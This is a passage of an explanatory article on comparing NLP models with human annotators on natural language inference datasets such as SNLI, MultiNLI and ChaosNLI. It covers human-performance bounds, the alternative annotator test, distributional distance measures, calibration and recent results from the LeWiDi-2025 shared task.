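If SNLI's wrong gold labels were corrected, SemBERT would lose credit for each pair where it had predicted the wrong label and gain credit for each pair where it had predicted the right one. Its accuracy would fall to the 0.879 bound if the losses exceeded the gains by 4% of all pairs. Nie and colleagues' 100-vote relabelling changed about 4% of the development set's gold labels, so if the new majorities are right, a similar model would have to repeat nearly all of the old mistakes to lose that much. A model is unlikely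 to repeat labels that were wrong by chance. It is more likely to repeat mistakes that most people make, such as choosing entailment because two sentences share many words, and another vote would not reveal those.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on 100 images for each of two tasks where the answer was known by construction. Ten annotators judged which colour or shape occurred most often in each image. They were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes, and both assumptions held. But the models in these tests learned from computer-generated labels, so the tests don't cover the most worrying case, where a model learns the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of oracle labels wherever possible, which in NLI could mean pairs that experts have discussed until they agree.

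Some pairs would have no oracle label even after such a discussion, because more than one label is defensible, and "more accurate than humans" has no meaning for them. One could leave these pairs out of both calculations, but the result would then apply only to the remaining pairs.

The certificate also applies only to the average annotator. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but loses to two of the three people. Similarly, the best annotator can exceed SNLI's 0.879, and so can a panel's majority.

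### Low agreement doesn't make certification easier

The human bound is lower on tasks where people often disagree, but a model can still fail to exceed it. In the paper's sentiment data, three people rated each sentence, and the researchers sorted the average ratings into five classes from very negative to very positive. Pairwise agreement was about 44%, which gives a human bound of 0.660. The best model in the comparison scored 0.591, so the method could not certify that it outperforms humans.

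Disagreement lowers the human bound, but it also makes the aggregated label less reliable. A model that always gave the oracle label would score only as high as the aggregated label's accuracy, so it would fail the test if that accuracy were below 66%.

A less extreme example has five equally common classes and three annotators who are each right 60% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. Any two of them agree 40% of the time, so the human bound is 0.632. If three-way ties are settled at random, the majority label is right 72% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, would match the majority label on about 62% of items, which is below the human bound even though the model is 25 points more accurate than the average annotator.

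A failed certificate therefore doesn't mean that people are better. The sentiment model's accuracy is at least 0.591 under the assumptions, and the average person's is at most 0.660, so either may be ahead. More annotators per sentence would make the aggregated label more reliable and might settle the question.

### When a model may stand in for an annotator

Often researchers don't need a model that beats people. They want to know whether it can label the rest of a dataset about as well as another annotator would. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for this purpose. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

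1. Set aside one annotator. Work out how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
2. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, *ε*. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
3. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
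4. Accept the model as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

The umbrella pair, with its 3–1–1 vote for neutral, illustrates the first step. If we set aside the person who chose contradiction, none of the other four agree with that person, but three agree with a model that answers "neutral". If we set aside a neutral voter instead, two of the other four agree with both that voter and the model, so the voter and the model tie.

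Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. For example, with an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, it would pass if it did worse than each expert on 25% of items, better on 10% and equally well on the rest.

To test whether a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues set the allowance to zero and compare the model's answers and people's answers with known correct ones. In their exam example, the model beats at most one person in three, which describes the result better than the two averages do.

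Calderon and colleagues prove that, without known answers, a model gets the best possible result by always giving the majority label. The test therefore cannot reward a model for being right when most annotators are wrong. It also becomes easier to pass if the annotators do poor work, so Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report annotator agreement and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

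The test needs annotators who each label many of the same items, which crowdsourced datasets often lack. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *AltRA-Test* by ignoring who gave which vote. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items and three human votes per item, then replace one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if they can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement, measured as one minus Krippendorff's alpha, by less than 10%.

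One dataset had known answers: a set of small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on an easy task where people are right 94% of the time, but NLI annotators disagree far more.

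Omar and colleagues also used 300 of the inference items that had each received 100 votes in Nie and colleagues' study. Human alpha was only 0.28, probably because many of these items came from a pool of contested pairs. Replacing one vote in three with a model's label raised alpha for six of the 11 models, left it at 0.28 for two and lowered it for three. The highest values were 0.32 for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and 0.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra.

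These small differences don't show that six models understand the sentences better than people. A model that gives the most popular label raises agreement whether or not it understands them better. The allowance is also generous when people disagree this much. Here it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.28), or about 0.07, so even the model that lowered alpha to 0.23 stayed within it, although sampling error could still make that model fail the test. With SNLI's kappa of 0.70, the allowance would be about 0.03. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and warn that it can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

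### Recent scores on MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the accuracy of three commercially hosted models. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, and one, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The last row shows the square-root bound calculated from each dataset's pairwise agreement, which is about 79% for MultiNLI and 80% for Adversarial NLI based on the published vote figures.

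| | MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Most the average annotator could score against the oracle label | about 89% | about 89% |

None of these scores supports a claim that a model outperforms humans. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o scores more than ten points below Nangia and Bowman's panel, a gap far larger than the panel's margin of error. It also scores below the 85% that individual annotators reach when compared with the majority of the other four, though the model was scored by a different rule.

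The scores don't show that people understand the sentences better, either. Nangia and Bowman's workers had 20 practice examples, whereas prompted general-purpose models may not know how a dataset's annotators treat small additions or unclear reference. BigBird, an older system trained on labelled examples, reached about 88% on MultiNLI. Much of GPT-4o's shortfall could come from unfamiliar conventions rather than poor reasoning. Giving it the workers' practice examples would be a simple way to test this.

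The items in Adversarial NLI were selected in two ways that favour people, since workers wrote them to fool models and checkers had to confirm them. The 18-point gap between GPT-4o and the human bound on these items would probably be smaller on ordinary text. The selection may be less unfair to GPT-4o than to the much older models that the workers set out to fool.

The same experiments give a reason for caution about high scores. When the researchers deleted the nouns from the text, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, compared with 26% on Adversarial NLI. Much of the information it uses to find the gold label in MultiNLI apparently remains without the nouns. Declerck and colleagues describe earlier models that did surprisingly well on several inference datasets without seeing the premise, because words such as "not" often revealed the label. People might also guess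 some labels from sentences without nouns, so a human score on the same altered text would make the 56% easier to interpret.

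## Scoring models against the spread of human answers

The comparisons so far use one label per item, even where people are evenly divided. One SNLI pair describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. When Nie and colleagues asked 100 people about it, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. It makes little sense to mark either answer wrong, but a model that gives entailment a probability of 99% poorly predicts how people read the pair, and that error is worth measuring.

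### A hundred votes per item

Nie and colleagues built the ChaosNLI dataset for this purpose. It includes their 100 new votes on each of SNLI's 1,514 bare-majority development items, which earlier sections used, and 100 votes on each of 1,599 bare-majority MultiNLI items, for a total of 3,113 items.

The researchers were studying disagreement, so they couldn't use it to spot careless workers. Instead they tested workers on easy items, on which over 95% of 50 earlier annotators had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants failed a five-item entry test. One in ten later items was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of the checks right.

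The new majority differed from the old gold label on 32% of the MultiNLI items, compared with 25% for SNLI. (The paper's introduction gives 20% for SNLI, but its detailed counts support 25%.) The number of items with a neutral majority rose from 677 to 813 in SNLI but fell from 721 to 583 in MultiNLI, where the number with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741.

These items make up only about 15% of each development set, so they are not typical of their sources. Assuming no other labels would change, the changed labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's full development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's.

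Nie and colleagues tested nine models, including BERT and RoBERTa, whose scores are now only of historical interest. They sorted the items into five equal groups by the entropy of their human labels. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. Some of that fall is unavoidable. In one pair, a woman "crafts a design on a loom" and the hypothesis is that she is sewing. The vote was 35 for entailment, 34 for contradiction and 31 for neutral, so another 100 people could easily produce a different most common label.

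The choice of gold label also changes how good the models look. RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy on both parts of the dataset:

| Comparison on ChaosNLI items | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with the original gold label | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| Majority of 100 people with the original gold label | 75.0% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa-large with the majority of 100 people | 78.7% | 63.5% |
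| Majority of 100 further people with the majority of the first 100 (200 items) | 94% | 86% |

RoBERTa-large predicted the original labels as well as the majority vote of 100 people did, but it was 15 to 22 points behind another panel of 100 at predicting that majority vote. The original labels, each based on five votes, were too noisy on these items to reveal the gap. On MultiNLI, the model matched the original labels more often than the new ones, so it had probably learned some labelling habits specific to the dataset.

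### Two measures of distance

Accuracy uses only the model's top label. To compare all of its probabilities with the votes, let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the share of people who chose label *j* and *q<sub>j</sub>* the probability the model gives it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, use total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

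Total variation distance is the share of votes that would have to change labels for the human and model distributions to match. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, *m<sub>j</sub>* = (*p<sub>j</sub>* + *q<sub>j</sub>*)/2:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

A label with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. Here are both measures for the parachute pair, with an invented model:

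| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Midpoint | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

The total variation distance is (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.05)/2 = 0.35. With natural logarithms, the two sums in the divergence are 0.084 and 0.085, so the divergence is about 0.085. With base-2 logarithms it is 0.122. Many papers instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.29 with natural logarithms and 0.35 with base-2 logarithms. Papers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance to "JSD", so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure and logarithm base.

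Nie and colleagues report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, apparently with natural logarithms. The closest model was 0.22 from the human distribution on SNLI and 0.31 on MultiNLI. Ignoring the text and giving every label a probability of one third scores 0.38 on SNLI and 0.30 on MultiNLI, so no model beat this baseline on MultiNLI.

### The human ceiling for a distance

Another 100 people were only 0.06 to 0.07 away from the first 100 on the same measure. Most datasets have no second panel, but splitting the annotators into two groups gives a similar estimate:

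1. Divide each item's annotators at random into two equal halves. If people labelled many items, keep all of a person's votes in the same half, so that their habits don't affect both.
2. Calculate the distance between the two halves' label shares and average it over the items.
3. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

Each half has fewer votes than the full panel, so chance makes two halves differ more than two full panels would. Suppose the population is evenly split between two labels and an item has 100 votes. Two halves of 50 will be about 0.08 apart in total variation distance, and two full panels of 100 about 0.06 apart. A model that predicted the population's exact shares would be about 0.04 from the 100 votes. In general, the best achievable distance is about half the split-half figure, so a model that equals the split-half figure can still improve.

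Baan and colleagues estimated a human ceiling by drawing 20 of ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item and scoring them against all 100. This slightly understates human error because the 100 votes include the 20 being scored. Votes from 20 new people would be about 22% further from the 100. Even so, a RoBERTa model's errors were far larger. Half of its items would have to move to a different error range for its errors to have the same spread as the human sample's, compared with 2% for a second human sample.

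### More items or more votes per item?

Five votes give a poor estimate of a distribution. The table shows how much the shares in a random sample of votes differ, on average, from the true shares in the population.

| Votes | Distance on a 60/40 item | Distance on a 90/10 item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

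This noise can make a worse model look better. On a 90/10 item with five votes, a model that gives the exact shares has an average total variation distance of 0.12 from the votes, while one that puts 100% on the popular label has a distance of 0.10. Baan and colleagues say total variation distance has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best by giving the true shares. That holds when the votes match the true shares exactly, but not when there are only a few votes.

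Squared error, the sum of (*p<sub>j</sub>* − *q<sub>j</sub>*)² over the labels, avoids this problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give the expected squared error of *m* random votes:

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(1 - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

When a few votes are used to estimate the spread of human answers, their average squared error is the chance that two random people disagree, divided by the number of votes. SNLI's pairwise agreement is 80%, so five votes have an average squared error of 0.20/5 = 0.04. Scoring models against these votes adds the same 0.04 to every model's expected error, so it doesn't change their order. Researchers can also estimate this amount from the pairwise agreement in the same votes and subtract it.

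More items are usually better for ranking models, while more votes per item are better for studying individual items, measuring entropy or reporting total variation distance. For example, suppose researchers can collect 10,000 votes to estimate a model's average squared error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 across items, 100 items with 100 votes each give a margin of error of about 0.04. With 2,000 items and five votes each, the margin would be under 0.02, even if having fewer votes per item doubled the standard deviation.

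Using only a few votes per item can distort other statistics too. Li and colleagues measured how varied the errors of 32 models were, expressing the result as a number of independent human votes. For SNLI, the result was 6.5 when the reference was all 100 ChaosNLI votes per item, but 4.4 when it was only five. The smaller sample gave noisier estimates of the share of votes for each label, and because every model was compared with the same estimates, the noise looked like an error the models had in common.

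### Why calibration tests mislead

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among predictions made with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. The usual test, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

Baan and colleagues show that this test penalises a model for describing disagreement correctly. They imagined an oracle that predicts the exact share of annotators who chose each label for every item. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the majority label's average share is 75%, so the oracle's calibration error is 0.25. RoBERTa's error was 0.14, so it would count as better calibrated than the oracle.

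Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, although the researchers had chosen the constant on the test data to show the method at its best. The average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

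The usual test is valid if the aim is to predict the gold label. On an item that splits 80/20, a five-person vote picks the popular label 94% of the time, so a model should be 94% confident about the gold label but 80% confident about the next person's answer. Scoring the model against a randomly chosen vote would test its confidence about the next person's answer. The oracle would pass that test, but so would a model that ignored the text and always gave the dataset's overall label shares, so researchers also need a distance measure.

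### Estimating the spread from a few explanations

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) compared early language models with the human votes in ChaosNLI. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) described the match as poor and tried to improve it by showing models a few human explanations. They used 341 MultiNLI items for which Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected four labels, each with an explanation. They posed each item as a multiple-choice question and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each of the three answers over every order of the options.

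*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, added GPT-4o and tested model-written explanations.

| Estimate | Total variation distance from the 100 votes |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI's gold label alone | 0.435 |
| One third for each label | 0.350 |
| Mixtral alone | 0.340 |
| The four explained labels, as shares | 0.296 |
| MultiNLI's five votes, as shares | 0.295 |
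| GPT-4o alone | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o with model-written explanations for all three labels | 0.275 |
| Mixtral with the human labels and explanations | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o with the human labels and model-written explanations | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o with the human labels and explanations | 0.223 |

GPT-4o alone appears to do slightly better than five people, but these items came from a pool of items chosen because their five votes had split. Many of those splits were partly due to chance, so the five votes tend to overstate the disagreement. Five random votes on an item with a 60/30/10 distribution would be only about 0.23 away from that distribution on average, roughly as close as the best result in the table.

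Most of GPT-4o's improvement seems to come from the human labels. It did almost equally well regardless of who wrote the explanations, but much worse without the labels. Averaging the four labels with the model's own probabilities would be a useful baseline, since combining two noisy estimates often helps.

### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition called Learning with Disagreements. For natural language inference, teams had to predict the first-round labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators gave to 500 MultiNLI items. In one task, teams predicted the share of annotators who chose each label, and in the other they predicted each annotator's choices.

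The leading team, twinhter, predicted label shares that differed from the actual shares by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 30 points for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. These figures are half the published scores, which double the average gap. On individual choices, twinhter's error rate was 12%, compared with 35% for the baseline. The team used a fairly small model based on BERT and beat teams that prompted large language models.

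These scores probably overstate how well the systems would do in ordinary use. The same four people labelled the training and test items, so systems could learn their labelling habits. Twinhter's input also included the annotators' explanations, which can reveal the label. The team Uncertain Mis(Takes), which tied with twinhter for first place on label shares, generated its own explanations with a language model, and its average gap was 15 points.

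Several teams predicted each annotator's choice and then combined the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The average gap was 19 points. The method needs a record of each person's past choices, which many datasets don't publish.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Their training often rewards a single correct answer, which could make them overconfident when people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with ordinary chat models built from the same base. The data covered hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences, not natural language inference.

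The reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of comparisons on contested items, compared with 62% on a random sample of items. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped in about 70% of comparisons on both kinds of item. The reasoning models' training therefore seems to be more of a problem than the reasoning itself.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after they reasoned. Reasoning moved six of the seven closer to the human distribution on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Accuracy rose for all seven on SNLI but fell for five on MultiNLI. A model trained to reason may do unusually poorly when it has to answer immediately, so these results don't contradict Ni and colleagues' result.

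The gains were also modest. After reasoning, the models' divergences were 0.07 to 0.08 on MultiNLI and 0.12 to 0.13 on SNLI. These figures appear to use natural logarithms and no square root. If so, assigning one third to every label would give a divergence of at least 0.09 on MultiNLI and 0.15 on SNLI.

The researchers also gave each model the reasoning text written by the other models. On MultiNLI, the choice of text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. Which model read the text explained 83% of the variation in divergence. The reasoning text largely determines which label the model ranks first, but has little effect on how the model divides the remaining probability.

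### Thirty-two models and a few human votes

Combining models might produce a spread of answers closer to the human one. Li and colleagues asked 32 models for one label each on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, and used the share of models choosing each label to predict the share of humans choosing it. The squared error was 0.197 on MultiNLI and 0.091 on SNLI. By the formula for random votes, these predictions are as accurate as 2.3 and 3.8 human votes, respectively.

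More models would hardly help, because the models make many of the same errors. Li and colleagues project that adding similar models indefinitely would raise the figures only to 2.4 and 4.0. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared errors against a single correct label and found that nine commercial models were worth about two independent votes.

The 32 models might have done better if they had been able to express uncertainty. Li and colleagues allowed each only one label, at a setting that makes its answers as consistent as possible. Ni and colleagues found that, on contested items, asking a model what percentage of people would choose each label beat asking it repeatedly and counting its answers in 98% of comparisons. Still, for a few hundred items, asking five people is currently a better way to get the human distribution than asking 32 models for one label each.

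### Objections to using the distribution

The distribution of human labels includes mistakes. Even after practice, ChaosNLI's workers got only about 92% of the easy check items right, so a few votes on a clear item may be slips. A model that gives the obvious label 100% then scores a few hundredths worse because it doesn't predict those slips. This difference is small compared with current models' distances of 0.2 or more from the human distribution, but it will matter more as models improve. Mistakes that many people share are a bigger problem, because collecting more votes doesn't remove them. Asking annotators to defend their labels can remove some.

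Only some disagreement is random error. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could recognise which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It identified the right annotator 57% of the time from one example and 96% from the average of 50, compared with 25% by chance. The annotators also differed in how often they chose each label. This shows that annotators have stable habits, but some of these are writing habits, and an annotator can be consistently wrong.

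Crowdworkers may also not represent the people who will use a system. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one set of votes can combine groups with different views, in which case the overall shares describe none of them. A majority label from the same crowd has the same problem but hides it. Researchers can at least say who voted and, where they have the data, report groups separately. For medical questions, lay votes cannot replace an expert's answer, however many are collected.

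Some uses also need a single answer. A fact-checking program, for example, must either flag a claim or leave it alone. A predicted distribution can still help, because the program's designers can set how much support a label needs before the program acts on it, and send divided cases to a person. For these uses, accuracy on the final decision should remain the main score, with the distance between the predicted distribution and the human votes reported alongside it.

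### Reporting accuracy by level of agreement

A simpler option is to keep ordinary accuracy but report it separately for items with high and low agreement. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) proposes a version of this for models that moderate videos. It uses majority labels for questions on which Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.667 and compares distributions for the rest.

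A paper that tested models on 300 videos reports that larger models did best on high-agreement questions but often lost to medium-sized ones on the rest. The evidence for this is mixed. In one of the two model families, the largest model also led on most measures for low-agreement questions. In the other, the medium-sized model was as good as the largest on high-agreement questions.

For SNLI, anyone can use the published votes to group test items by whether five, four or three votes match. A model's accuracy in each group should be judged against human performance on the same kind of item. On development items with only three matching votes, the majority vote of 100 people matched the gold label 75% of the time, so a model that scores 75% there does about as well as that majority. The same score on unanimous items would mean that the model gets many items wrong that people agree on.
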